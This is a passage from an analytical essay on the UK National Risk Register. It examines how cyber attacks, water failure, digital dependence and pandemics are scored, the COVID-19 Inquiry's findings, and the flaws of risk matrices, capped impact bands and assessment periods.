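Some protective measures avoid much of this difficulty. The UK restricts access to chemicals used to make explosives, which reduces an attacker's capability against every target. Martyn's Law will require certain premises and events to take steps to limit the harm from an attack. Attackers could instead choose places the law does not cover, although the more venues it covers, the fewer easy alternatives they will have. To compare these two measures, ministers need an estimate of the total risk across all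 targets, which separate scores for each type of attack do not provide.

Frequency data for accidents is not always better than for attacks. Terrorists have attacked the British public several times in the past decade, but Great Britain has never had a national power failure. The record of small attacks is therefore better evidence than anything available for a total blackout. With the grid, however, engineers can study how the parts fail and expect them to keep failing in similar ways.

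### One blackout, two entries

The separation between attacks and accidents also breaks down when both have the same result. Officials list extreme weather, a series of technical faults and a cyber attack among the causes of a national power failure. Yet the register classes the risk as an accident or system failure and assesses it over five years.

The same blackout also appears among the malicious risks. In the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry for electricity infrastructure, attackers encrypt, steal or destroy data, or disrupt the systems that run the network, and the transmission system fails. Officials plot this scenario only as part of a group of cyber attacks on infrastructure, which also covers gas, fuel, nuclear sites, health care, transport and telecommunications. As The Record pointed out, the group's average impact is only moderate, although the register rates the failure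 of the transmission system as catastrophic.

The group's average likelihood of 5% to 25% over two years is too high for the blackout. If the chance of a national power failure from any cause is at most 5% over five years, the chance of one from a cyber attack must be lower still. Other attacks in the group must be more likely, and are probably less harmful. The point on the matrix therefore makes a cyber-induced blackout look more likely and less severe than the government believes it is.

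A minister trying to prevent blackouts needs to know how much of the risk comes from storms and how much from hackers, because stronger pylons don't protect against malware. Anyone adding up the expected losses in the register would also count a blackout caused by a cyberattack twice.

### Water: from the lowest band to the highest

The loss of drinking water has moved further than almost any other entry. In both the 2023 and 2025 editions, it was in the lowest impact band, where the only other risks in 2025 were an earthquake, the insolvency of a fuel supplier, a terrorist attack overseas and an outbreak of the plant disease *Xylella fastidiosa*.

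The impact rating for water failure rose four bands in 2026, which on the published scales corresponds to about 625 times as many deaths or 10,000 times the cost. Those figures may not apply here, because the government attributes the change to new analysis of the effects on essential services, and it has not published a scale for those effects.

Under the older entry, water companies could bring in tankers, hand out bottled water and help one another, and they had to provide an alternative supply within 24 hours. In the 2026 guide, the UK Government warns that these standard measures may be overwhelmed if an outage affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks or months. Officials might then consider moving people to areas that still have water. The new score, unlike the older one, probably does not assume that the emergency supplies would be adequate.

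The likelihood also rose, from at most the 1–5% band in 2025 to the 5–25% band in 2026. The guide explains the new impact score but not the new likelihood. Officials may have changed the scenario, found treatment works to be less reliable than they had thought, or both.

The government attributes the new score to new analysis, not to any deterioration in the water system, so the risk was presumably about as serious in 2025 as a year later. Anyone who used the 2025 matrix to decide where to spend money would have put water near the bottom of the list. Local planners had the same problem. In April, three months before the national score changed, Staffordshire Prepared (2026), the county's partnership of emergency services and councils, still rated the impact of a water failure as very low and put its likelihood at 0.2% to 1%. Local scores can properly differ from national ones, but a difference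 this large more likely reflects the older assessment.

The new entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure has the same likelihood as the accidental failure of treatment works, 5% to 25%, but its impact is rated moderate, two bands lower. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attackers take over the computers that control a water company's equipment and install destructive malware, so the company can no longer monitor or operate its systems. A large population loses water and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months. The attack may affect fewer people than the accident or leave part of the supply working, but without those details readers cannot tell why its impact is rated lower.

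TechRadar's *Experts warn UK's basic infrastructure at risk after hackers target drinking water* reports five cyber attacks on British drinking-water suppliers since January 2024, more than in any earlier two-year period. None affected the safety of the supply. The attacks are evidence of intent and some capability, but they are much less informative about whether a more determined attacker could shut down a treatment works. Past attacks are also an uncertain guide to future ones, particularly as AI makes cyber attacks easier to launch.

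### A threat the MPs found missing

Officials can correct a wrong score when they reassess a risk, but a risk missing from the register has no score to correct. On 22 April 2026, Siân Berry (2026) and three other MPs, each from a different party, wrote to the minister responsible for the register and to the chairs of two parliamentary committees about one such omission. They were concerned that a foreign government could use its legal powers to make a technology company cut off, interfere with or spy on digital services in the UK.

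The MPs cited countries and companies that already plan for this. France is moving senior civil servants to open-source software under its own control, and the German armed forces are adopting a similar system. European banks are building their own card payment network to reduce their dependence on American companies. The UK, meanwhile, had contracted the American company Palantir to supply core parts of the Ministry of Defence's data systems. British governments have recognised the danger before, when they acted on the country's dependence on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

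A backup system from the same country as the original can keep a service running after an ordinary cyber attack, but it is useless if that country's government has ordered its companies to stop supplying the UK. Berry and her colleagues use this difference to answer the obvious defence of the register, which is that it contains representative risks, not every possible one, and that its cyber attack scenarios already cover the loss of digital services. Their argument is strong by the register's own criteria, because officials are supposed to add a scenario when it would require significantly different planning.

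The government could also argue that dependence on foreign technology is a chronic risk, a category it analyses separately. That analysis covers reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. The MPs accepted that dependence is chronic but argued that a decision to exploit it would be a specific, acute event. They asked the government to add that event to the register, lead a national debate on digital dependence and release more of its analysis of chronic technology risks.

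When the new edition appeared in July, the government's announcement and guide did not list the use of foreign legal powers among the additions.

This risk may be missing partly because it would be awkward to score. The legal powers already exist, so there is little doubt about capability, and the UK's dependence on foreign suppliers makes it vulnerable. Almost all the uncertainty is about intent. For American suppliers, officials would have to estimate the chance that the United States, a close ally, would use its laws against the UK within two years, and then decide whether to publish the estimate.

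## The pandemic entry before and after COVID-19

By the time COVID-19 reached Britain in 2020, officials had ranked a pandemic at or near the top of the national risk assessment for more than a decade. They expected a surge of hospital patients and hundreds of thousands of deaths, and they had stockpiled medicines. But the country had no system for tracing and isolating large numbers of infected people, and officials had not fully assessed what a lockdown would do to schools or the economy. The high ranking hid these gaps, which came from the scenarios that officials had based it on.

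### Influenza and everything else

In the registers from 2008 to 2020, officials based the pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, as the UK government later acknowledged. They reasoned that any new respiratory disease would behave much like influenza, spreading quickly between people in close contact with few countermeasures ready, so a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases too.

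New diseases other than influenza had a separate entry with a far smaller scenario. Officials modelled that scenario on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that infected more than 8,000 people worldwide in the early 2000s before health authorities contained it.

In its *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), the Cabinet Office estimated that an influenza pandemic could cause symptoms in up to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It estimated that an emerging infectious disease could make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. It also thought an emerging disease was less likely than pandemic influenza to spread within the UK.

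In its classified 2016 assessment, released years later, the Cabinet Office (2024) judged that an emerging disease from abroad would at worst infect returning travellers, their families and close contacts, and then hospital staff. Officials thought sustained spread through the population was unlikely. They had high confidence in the influenza assessment but low confidence in this one, because they had much less evidence about emerging diseases.

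The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* rated an influenza-type pandemic as the most severe non-malicious risk, with the maximum impact score of five. An emerging infectious disease scored three. It would be airborne and hard to trace, and it might resemble SARS or Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, which caused an outbreak in South Korea in 2015. Officials acknowledged some uncertainty about whether a different airborne disease would spread as those had. But the scenario they scored was small, with 2,000 cases and 200 deaths, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*.

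| Assessment | People ill in a pandemic | Deaths in a pandemic | Cases of an emerging disease | Deaths from an emerging disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 register | Up to half the population | 20,000–750,000 | Several thousand | Up to 100 |
| 2019 classified assessment | 32.8 million | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2022 classified assessment | Half the population | 840,000 | Up to 2,000 | Up to 500 |

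Planners took their figures from these scenarios. In 2019, the influenza pandemic scenario alone determined how many extra deaths the country should be able to handle. The next deadliest scenario, a spell of cold and snow, would kill up to 3,000 people.

The scenarios also determined which capabilities officials asked for. Influenza has a short incubation period, so many people would fall ill within a short time. The government already held antiviral medicines for people with symptoms, and in 2017 it expected a vaccine to take at least four to six months. The 2019 summary for influenza therefore called for disease surveillance, stockpiles, plans for a surge in patients, plans for excess deaths, and messages encouraging hygiene and social distancing. It did not mention contact tracing, which was listed with quarantine facilities under emerging infectious disease, where the scenario was an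 outbreak of 2,000 cases.

### What COVID-19 did

COVID-19 fitted neither scenario. It caused about 51,000 deaths in the UK in its first six months, according to the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the public body responsible for protection against infectious disease. That was about 255 times the death toll in the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, but only 6% of the 820,000 deaths in the influenza scenario. Many more people died after those six months.

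The second comparison makes COVID-19 look milder than it was. Officials assumed in the influenza scenario that countermeasures would not work, whereas in 2020 the government closed much of the country to slow the virus. Nobody knows exactly how many people would have died without the closures.

Those closures caused harm that officials had not assessed. In the influenza scenario, businesses suffered because their staff were ill, with up to a fifth of people off work in the peak weeks. Officials gave the economic damage the maximum score and expected disruption to education, but they did not assess the effects of ordering healthy people to stay at home and closing schools to most children for months.

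UK economic output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, the largest drop on record. The Pandemic Diseases Capabilities Board, a government group created in 2021 to replace one that dealt only with influenza, attributed part of the fall to the lockdown. In April 2022 it warned that the risk assessments still lacked a full assessment of such measures, and called this "a significant gap".

The omission follows partly from the method. If officials score a pandemic as though nobody can slow it down, they have no reason to score the side effects of slowing it down. That may be acceptable for a flood, because pumps and rescue boats do little damage. In a pandemic, the response can be one of the main sources of harm. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes how one harm can lead to another when a government restricts normal life to protect health, borrows to support people who cannot work, and later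 has less money for health care.

### What the Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on preparedness in July 2024. In the accompanying *Chairs statement M1* (2024), she concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that its preparations were inadequate for the one that struck.

The Inquiry's main criticism of the risk assessment was that officials used influenza as their only pandemic-scale scenario. Other government bodies took this to mean that no other disease would need preparations of that size. The Inquiry accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, that experts across the Western world had said so, and that it was reasonable to include a smaller outbreak like SARS. But it called the lack of a coronavirus pandemic scenario a fundamental error, because such a pandemic was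 foreseeable after SARS and MERS.

In 2013, an expert committee advised the health department that an emerging disease was likely, but that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. The department nevertheless used SARS as the sole basis for its scenario.

Officials also wrote repeatedly in the assessments between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but received no UK-wide plan for SARS, MERS or any similar disease. It found only an interim plan from 2003 and another from 2014, both written for individual health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

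Several witnesses and departments defended the assessment by describing COVID-19 as a "black swan", a catastrophe too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. The Inquiry rejected this because two dangerous coronaviruses had emerged in the previous twenty years. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the assessment on more practical grounds. She said it was unreasonable to plan for everything, that the system relied on adapting general capabilities to events, and that her staff could not realistically have produced several pandemic scenarios.

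Hammond's argument has some force for the assessment as a whole, because three scenarios for every risk would roughly triple the work. The argument is much weaker when applied to one extra scenario for the most serious non-malicious risk on the list, since officials wrote separate scenarios for four animal diseases in 2022.

The Inquiry also found that the government had done more to plan for deaths than to prevent them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, said that the register assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and did not mention how to stop this. He called it a failure of doctrine, and Jeremy Hunt, one of his predecessors, agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it also needed a plan in case prevention failed.

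Officials had assumed that countermeasures would fail against influenza and that basic contact tracing would contain an emerging disease. So they did not have to consider a disease that was spreading through the whole country but that testing, tracing and isolation might still slow.

The government already knew about this weakness. Mark Walport, then its chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the assessment fairly well to respond to emergencies and recover from them, but inconsistently to decide how to prevent them. He raised the issue twice more in 2014. In 2017, officials set up a board to oversee the next assessment. Its members thought supporting decisions about prevention was an admirable aim, but worried that it would make the document less agile.

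In July 2019, Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, gave a similar warning, writing to Hammond that the method did not adequately capture how one risk can amplify another. She agreed to explore the problem, but COVID-19 arrived within months.

Officials paid little attention to which people a pandemic would hurt most. The UK entered the pandemic with large differences in health between rich and poor areas and between ethnic groups, and people who were already vulnerable suffered disproportionately. The full 2019 influenza assessment had only a short section on vulnerable groups. Most emergency plans didn't define these groups, and the others relied on medical conditions alone. In the 2020 register, published during the pandemic, the government asked planners to reduce the disproportionate harm to people at risk, but the Inquiry found this advice too vague to help.

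Finally, the Inquiry criticised officials for assessing risks without considering what the country could do about them. It recommended that they use each risk to work out which capabilities the country needs, and take existing capabilities into account when judging the size of the risk. If the UK could test and trace on a large scale, for example, a pandemic would probably kill fewer people, so its assessed impact should be lower.

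### The score, the scenario or how officials used them

Scoring was the smallest of the problems. An influenza pandemic already had the maximum impact score, and a more precise estimate of its likelihood would not have given the country a contact-tracing system. Even the score of three for an emerging disease was defensible for a contained outbreak with 200 deaths.

The scenarios did more damage, because officials had no scenario between a contained outbreak and an influenza pandemic that no countermeasure could slow. COVID-19 spread much like influenza but, like SARS, had no proven drug or vaccine. With even one scenario for a coronavirus pandemic, planners would have had to consider how to trace contacts if there were millions of cases, and what to do before a vaccine existed.

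But a better scenario would not have been enough, because departments also used the existing one poorly. They could have asked how to reduce the 820,000 deaths. A worst case in which every countermeasure fails helps planners decide how much mortuary space to prepare, but it is a bad starting point for deciding whether to try countermeasures. Walport had been pointing out the neglect of prevention since 2013. Officials also cited the missing SARS plan in successive assessments, and apparently nobody checked that it existed.

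The Inquiry proposes giving less weight to likelihood because governments should also plan for unlikely events, and the chief scientific advisers agreed that the focus on likelihood had been an error. This approach suits decisions about capabilities, but a minister dividing a budget between a pandemic and a national power failure still needs some idea of how often each will happen.

### What the reviews changed

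Two reviews reported well before the Inquiry. In September 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that the government write a range of scenarios for each risk, map the connections between risks, and base decisions more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood. In December 2021, a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, whose recommendations included more openness about the assessment. The government drew on both reviews when it revised its method for the classified assessment of 2022 and the register of 2023.

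The most visible change was to make the pandemic scenario generic. In the 2022 assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), any new pathogen can cause the pandemic, and officials no longer assume that it spreads in a particular way. Half the population falls ill. Of those, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die, which comes to about 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths.

COVID-19 changed the name of the disease and the list of capabilities in the entry, but the severity of the pandemic barely changed and the method of calculating deaths stayed the same. The older figure of 750,000 deaths is 2.5% of half of 60 million people, roughly the UK population in the mid-2000s. The 2019 figure of 820,000 is exactly 2.5% of 32.8 million cases, so officials seem to have kept the same fatality rate and updated the population.

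It is also unclear how far the new scenario covers diseases that spread through sex, food or insects. In the 2023 public version, the Cabinet Office described "an unmitigated respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", but calling the disease respiratory already assumes a route. In the classified text, officials mention a sexually transmitted pandemic only as a variation.

The list of capabilities changed more. For the first time, the pandemic summary calls for isolating suspected cases and for contact tracing that can expand with demand. It also calls for plans to manage the social, educational and economic effects. Officials added an indicator for the government's ability to deliver services and updated the one for disruption to education and child services. These changes address harms that officials had neglected before COVID-19.

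Officials also enlarged the emerging disease scenario. In the new version, up to 10 infected people arrive from abroad, the outbreak grows to as many as 2,000 cases, and a quarter of the patients die. Tracers may have to find as many as 200,000 contacts. The impact score rose from three to four, and officials now write that if containment failed, a large epidemic or a pandemic would follow, which the other entry covers.

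The emerging disease scenario still assumes that people show symptoms before they become infectious, or at the same time. Many people with COVID-19 passed on the virus before they felt ill, which made it much harder to contain. Planners who test their contact-tracing system only against this scenario would therefore miss transmission before symptoms, the problem that mattered most in 2020.

#### The assessment period

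The government changed the length of the assessment period twice:

| Assessment | Period for non-malicious risks |
|---|---|
| National Risk Assessment up to 2016, and the 2017 register | Five years |
| Separate National Security Risk Assessment, before 2019 | 20 years |
| Combined assessment of 2019 | One to two years |
| Assessment of 2022, and the registers of 2023, 2025 and 2026 | Five years |

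Before 2019, the government produced two classified assessments, one of domestic emergencies over five years and one of wider security risks over 20 years. Merging them allowed officials to compare malicious and non-malicious risks directly for the first time. Officials also shortened the assessment period to one to two years. In 2022 they restored the five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, reasoning that they could assess these confidently over a longer time, and kept two years for malicious risks.

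Changing the assessment period can change a risk's likelihood score even when the risk itself has not changed. A pandemic with a 2% chance each year has a 4% chance over two years, which scores three on the present scale, and a 9.6% chance over five years, which scores four. Officials reported in 2022 that both a pandemic and an emerging disease had become more likely since the previous assessment. Some of that increase may come from the longer period.

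The exclusion threshold changed less than it appears, so a rare catastrophe was about as likely to qualify in 2019 as before. In the 2014 and 2016 assessments, officials left out risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring over five years, which is about 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2019, the threshold was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years, which is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year.

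#### The reply to the Inquiry

The government replied to the Inquiry in January 2025 and reported on progress that July. It agreed that emergencies affecting the whole country need stronger central leadership, so the Cabinet Office now shares the lead on them with the responsible department. It declined to take responsibility for risks away from departments, and it rejected a single UK-wide strategy as unwieldy.

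The UK government (2025) reported several changes to risk assessment besides the new expert panels. It had built a tool to estimate how many people would be hit especially hard by each of certain emergencies, and planned to add a pandemic, including the effects of a lockdown, by the end of 2025. It was testing software that shows officials how risks are connected. It had also begun to design a trial with the Royal Academy of Engineering in which assessors would compare the country's capabilities with a wider range of scenarios.

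The government has not followed the central recommendation, to stop relying on one scenario for each risk. The Academy recommended the same change in 2021, but the government promised only to begin a review in late 2025 of how to give variations and extra scenarios more prominence. Likelihood also remains one of the matrix's two axes, although the Academy wanted it to matter less.

The software may help with linked risks, where progress had been slow. The Inquiry found that the 2022 assessment did not appear to mention them. For a pandemic, officials would need a map of these links and also estimates of how a particular closure would affect infections, schooling and public finances.

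### The entry in 2026

In June 2026, UKHSA published the first edition of its own assessment, which covers 22 health risks over five years. Its method is similar to the register's, but it averages its impact measures and concentrates on health. The greatest risks were an influenza pandemic and a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, both of which the pre-2020 assessments should have contained.

The influenza scenario adapts the pandemic entry in the 2025 register. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* quotes the same 840,000 deaths and 1.34 million hospital patients from that register. UKHSA adds that about 335,000 patients would need the highest level of critical care, and that the country would lose £1.9 trillion, 95 million working days and 270 million school days over two years.

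The working days lost come to fewer than three for each person who falls ill, about what sick leave alone might produce, so they probably exclude most of the time that businesses would be closed. The school days lost come to about 27 for each of the UK's roughly ten million pupils, far more than illness would explain, so UKHSA seems to have counted school closures. It does not show how it reached either total, or how much of the £1.9 trillion comes from the disease and how much from the response.

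In the coronavirus scenario, the UK has 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. That is less than an eighth of the deaths in the influenza scenario, but it is little guide to which virus is more dangerous, because UKHSA assumes that restrictions, testing and vaccination help to control the coronavirus. It also assumes that a vaccine is ready to roll out after about three months, which is optimistic for a worst case. In 2017, the government expected an influenza vaccine to take at least four to six months, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year.

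UKHSA also found that an influenza or coronavirus pandemic would disproportionately harm all five groups it examined: prisoners, people in adult social care, ethnic minorities, the most deprived fifth of the population, and socially excluded people such as the homeless. It has not yet written pandemic scenarios for diseases that are not respiratory, and warns that this may make respiratory diseases look worse by comparison.

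UKHSA chose not to assess "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, because it expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios and did not think its method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. The UK Government's 2026 register does include Disease X, which its pandemic entry represents. Both choices are reasonable. Planners can prepare in more detail for a named virus, but before 2020 they treated the virus they had named as if it represented all other pandemic threats.

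Pandemics still rank near the top of the register. Ministers note in the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published on the same day as the register, that biological risks regularly top the list. In the current entry, a pandemic has a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years, and up to half the population falls ill.

That likelihood fits influenza pandemics in general better than it fits the severe one in the scenario. UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the past century, which implies a chance of about 18% of at least one in five years, well within the band. But only the 1918 pandemic was comparable to the scenario, which officials in 2019 described as 1918-like. One such pandemic in a century implies a chance of about 5% in five years, at the very bottom of the band. The true figure could be higher, because a single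 event is weak evidence and travel and farming have changed since 1918. Still, 25% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of 840,000 deaths.

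## Disasters larger than the scale: the top impact band and the time window

The UK government's 2025 register includes a pandemic scenario in which up to 840,000 people die. The register's top impact band for deaths starts just above 1,000 and has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 840,000.

### Extending the scale

The four lower bands for deaths end at 8, 40, 200 and 1,000. Each limit is five times the one before it, so the top of band *k* is

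8 × 5^(*k* − 1)

The same rule can continue past the point where the register stops:

| Level | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 201–1,000 | Outbreak of an emerging disease (up to 500) |
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | Cold and snow in the 2019 assessment (up to 3,000) |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | COVID-19 in its first six months (about 51,000) |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million | Pandemic scenario (up to 840,000) |
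| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million | |
| 11 | 15.6–78 million | The whole UK population (about 69 million) |

Every row from level 5 to the bottom of the table scores five in the register. In the 2025 edition, an outbreak of an emerging disease and a pandemic shared a likelihood band, with the pandemic one impact band higher. The pandemic scenario had 1,680 times as many deaths as the outbreak, but a reader who knew that each band means about five times as many deaths would guess that it had only about five times as many.

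The cost scale covers a wider range because each band is ten times as wide as the one below it. UKHSA's estimate of £1.9 trillion for a severe influenza pandemic would be at level 7 if the scale were extended.

The cap matters most when someone tries to work out expected losses:

| Scenario | Deaths | Chance in five years | Expected deaths | Impact score | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
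| Invented accident | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 4 | 4 |
| Pandemic | 840,000 | 5% | 42,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Invented disaster that kills everyone in the UK | 69 million | 0.1% | 69,000 | 5 | 1 |

The 5% is the bottom of the pandemic's likelihood band, and the 0.1% is only an illustration. The pandemic is one cell above the accident on the matrix, but its expected loss is 168 times as large. The disaster that kills everyone has the largest expected loss, yet it is in the lowest likelihood column, where few readers would look for the country's greatest risk.

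That column is also open-ended. It holds everything below 0.2%, down to the minimum likelihood for inclusion. In the guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that minimum was generally 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.005% over five years. The largest possible expected loss in an ordinary cell is about 25 times the smallest, but expected deaths in the corner cell for rare catastrophes could range from 0.05 to 138,000.

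Six entries in the UK Government's 2026 matrix have an impact score of five, or catastrophic: a pandemic, a water failure, a national power failure, a civil nuclear accident, a radiation release from a site overseas, and larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The score does not show how far any of them exceeds 1,000 deaths. Some may not exceed that number, because an entry can also score five for damage to the economy or to essential services.

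Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a parliamentary inquiry defined extreme risks as those that could kill thousands of people. Risks of that size begin roughly where the register stops distinguishing disasters by impact.

### Risks in the wrong order

A matrix can rank two risks wrongly even when every band has an upper limit. Suppose one risk has a likelihood of 4.9% and would kill 1,000 people, and another has a likelihood of 5.1% and would kill 201. Both score four for impact, but the second has the higher likelihood score, so it ranks higher. Its expected loss is about 10 deaths, against 49 for the first.

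In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2008), Louis Anthony Cox concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than a tenth. The errors are worst when the more harmful risks are less likely.

One of Cox's examples uses a matrix with two bands on each axis. Probability and harm both run from 0 to 1, and the bands divide at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5, and medium if one of them is above. If probability and harm always add up to 0.75, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one. For example, a risk with a probability of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35 is low and has an expected loss of 0.14, while a risk with a probability of 0.1 and a harm of 0.65 is medium but has an expected loss of only 0.065. Cox called such matrices "worse than useless" because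 choosing between a medium and a low risk at random would give better results than following the matrix.

National emergencies are not arranged so neatly, but the worst ones do tend to be rare, which is the pattern that causes trouble.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel followed up this work in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a study of the oil and gas industry. They reviewed 30 papers by engineers who used matrices and found that the results depended on arbitrary choices, such as where to divide the bands and how to number them. They thought better design could not fix this problem, and recommended that engineers replace matrices with quantitative decision analysis.

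The equal steps in the UK register's scales limit how badly the matrix can misrank two risks, as long as both are in bands with an upper and a lower limit. If two such risks have the same impact score and neighbouring likelihood scores, the expected loss of the one that looks worse is at least about a fifth of the other's. The top impact band has no upper limit, so the error there can be far larger. A risk with a 4.9% chance of killing 840,000 people has an expected loss of about 41,000 deaths. A risk with a 5.1% chance of killing 1,001 people has an expected loss of about 51 deaths, but the matrix places it further to the right because it is more likely.

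This matters because people use the matrix to rank risks. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government lists the country's "most significant risks" based on likelihood and impact, and tells businesses that its consistent scales let them compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions.

### How assumptions change a ranking

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks from New Zealand, examined the assumptions behind such rankings in a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*. They invented six risks, A to F, with different probabilities and consequences, and ranked them by expected deaths. Then they changed four assumptions:

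- the scenario, which was either a challenging case or the worst case
- the time horizon, which was one year or 50 years
- the discount rate, which was 0% or 3% a year
- the decision rule for choosing between risks

The order of the six risks changed in seven of Boyd and Wilson's eight analyses. They also plotted the risks by likelihood and impact, and three clustered near the top right. A coloured matrix would show all three as urgent, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of another.

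The six risks were designed to demonstrate the problem, so seven out of eight is not an estimate of how often a real register would change. But the result means a government cannot defend a ranking without defending the assumptions behind it, which officials seldom explain to the public.

The assumptions affect a ranking in different ways. If two risks stay constant from year to year, a longer horizon multiplies the expected deaths from both by the same factor, and so does a discount rate. Their order stays the same. It changes when one of the risks is growing. In an invented example, one hazard has an expected loss of 110 deaths every year. Another has an expected loss of 5 deaths in the first year, 10 in the second, and so on up to 250 in the fiftieth:

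| Assumptions | Steady hazard | Growing hazard |
|---|---|---|
| First year only | 110 | 5 |
| 50 years, no discounting | 5,500 | 6,375 |
| 50 years, discounted at 3% | 2,830 | 2,516 |

The growing hazard is worse only over the long horizon and if future harm is not discounted. Flooding is a real example of a growing risk. The government expects the number of properties at risk in England to rise from 6.3 million to as many as 8 million by 2050, and a five-year assessment will capture little of that increase.

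Governments discount future benefits, counting them for less than present ones. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) argued that there was a case for cutting the UK Treasury's standard discount rate, then 3.5% a year, by more than one percentage point. A benefit 50 years away counts for 18% of its full value at a rate of 3.5%, and 29% at 2.5%.

Economists usually build the rate from three components:

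*r* = *δ* + *μg*

Here *δ* is a preference for benefits that come sooner, *g* is the expected growth in income, and *μ* measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The UK government's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* covers all three and the case for a rate that declines over time. The second term makes sense for money, since a pound is worth less to a richer person. It is harder to apply to deaths, because even if people in 2076 are richer than people today, that is no reason to think their lives matter less. If a government discounted future deaths only by *δ*, disasters late in the century would count for much more.

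The decision rule can also reverse a ranking. If the disaster that kills everyone had a 0.05% chance of happening in five years, its expected loss would be 34,500 deaths, less than the pandemic's 42,000. A minister who ranked risks by expected deaths would put the pandemic first, while one who wanted above all to avoid the worst possible outcome would still put the other disaster first.

#### Adding global catastrophes

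A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, and the worst of these could end humanity. In the second part of their paper, Boyd and Wilson examined five national assessments and found few such risks, if any. In *National Risk Assessments of Cross-Border Risks* (2023), Kevin Kohler reached a similar conclusion from nine assessments. Norwegian officials mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss the global effects.

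Boyd and Wilson then made simple estimates of the expected loss from risks that could end humanity, leaving aside the likelier but milder versions of the same disasters. They counted only people alive today, applied substantial discount rates and, in one version, looked only one year ahead. Several of these risks still had a higher expected loss than all the usual natural hazards combined. They therefore argue that ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is enough to justify taking such risks seriously, even without concern for distant generations.

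The conclusion depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well, but it can hold even if they are low. Suppose natural hazards killed 1,000 people in the UK in an average year. An event that would kill all 69 million residents would have the same expected annual deaths if its probability were 1 in 69,000 a year, which is slightly above the minimum for inclusion in the British assessment.

Recent history also suggests that a few extreme events account for most disaster deaths. Boyd and Wilson put the deaths from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar and the 2010 Haiti earthquake at about 200,000 each. The official worldwide toll from COVID-19 is about seven million, more than ten times the combined toll of those three disasters. According to Kohler, the pandemic was already worse than the most severe pandemic scenario in most national assessments, and only the Swiss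 and Dutch assessments had impact categories that reached roughly that high.

Boyd and Wilson would replace the matrix with a list of risks ranked by expected loss, after experts and the public have agreed on the scenarios, the period and the discount rate. They also suggest a chart in which the area of each rectangle is proportional to the expected harm, which would let readers see when one risk is a thousand times larger than another. But each area represents a single number, so the chart could hide uncertainty even more than a matrix does, unless officials published the range alongside it.

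### Five years or a century

The UK's five-year period also makes rare disasters look remote. Over a longer period, the same annual chance gives a very different figure:

| Annual chance | Five years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 18.5% | 70.6% | 98.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 1 in 625 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 14.8% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

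The top row is roughly the rate of influenza pandemics of any severity over the past century. The third row is Boyd and Wilson's estimate of the chance of a magnitude 7 volcanic eruption somewhere in the world, on a scale that runs to 8. Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted at that magnitude in 1815, and another such eruption could devastate agriculture worldwide. It would score two for likelihood over five years and four over a century.

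Some of this change is an artefact of defining likelihood as the chance that an event happens at least once. Over a longer period, the probability of a frequent event levels off near 100%, while that of a rare event keeps rising. The 1-in-25 event is about 185 times as likely as the 1-in-5,000 event over five years, but only about 50 times as likely over a century. Its expected number of occurrences, about four in the century, is still 200 times as high. A government that moved to a longer period would need to count expected occurrences to avoid introducing this new distortion.

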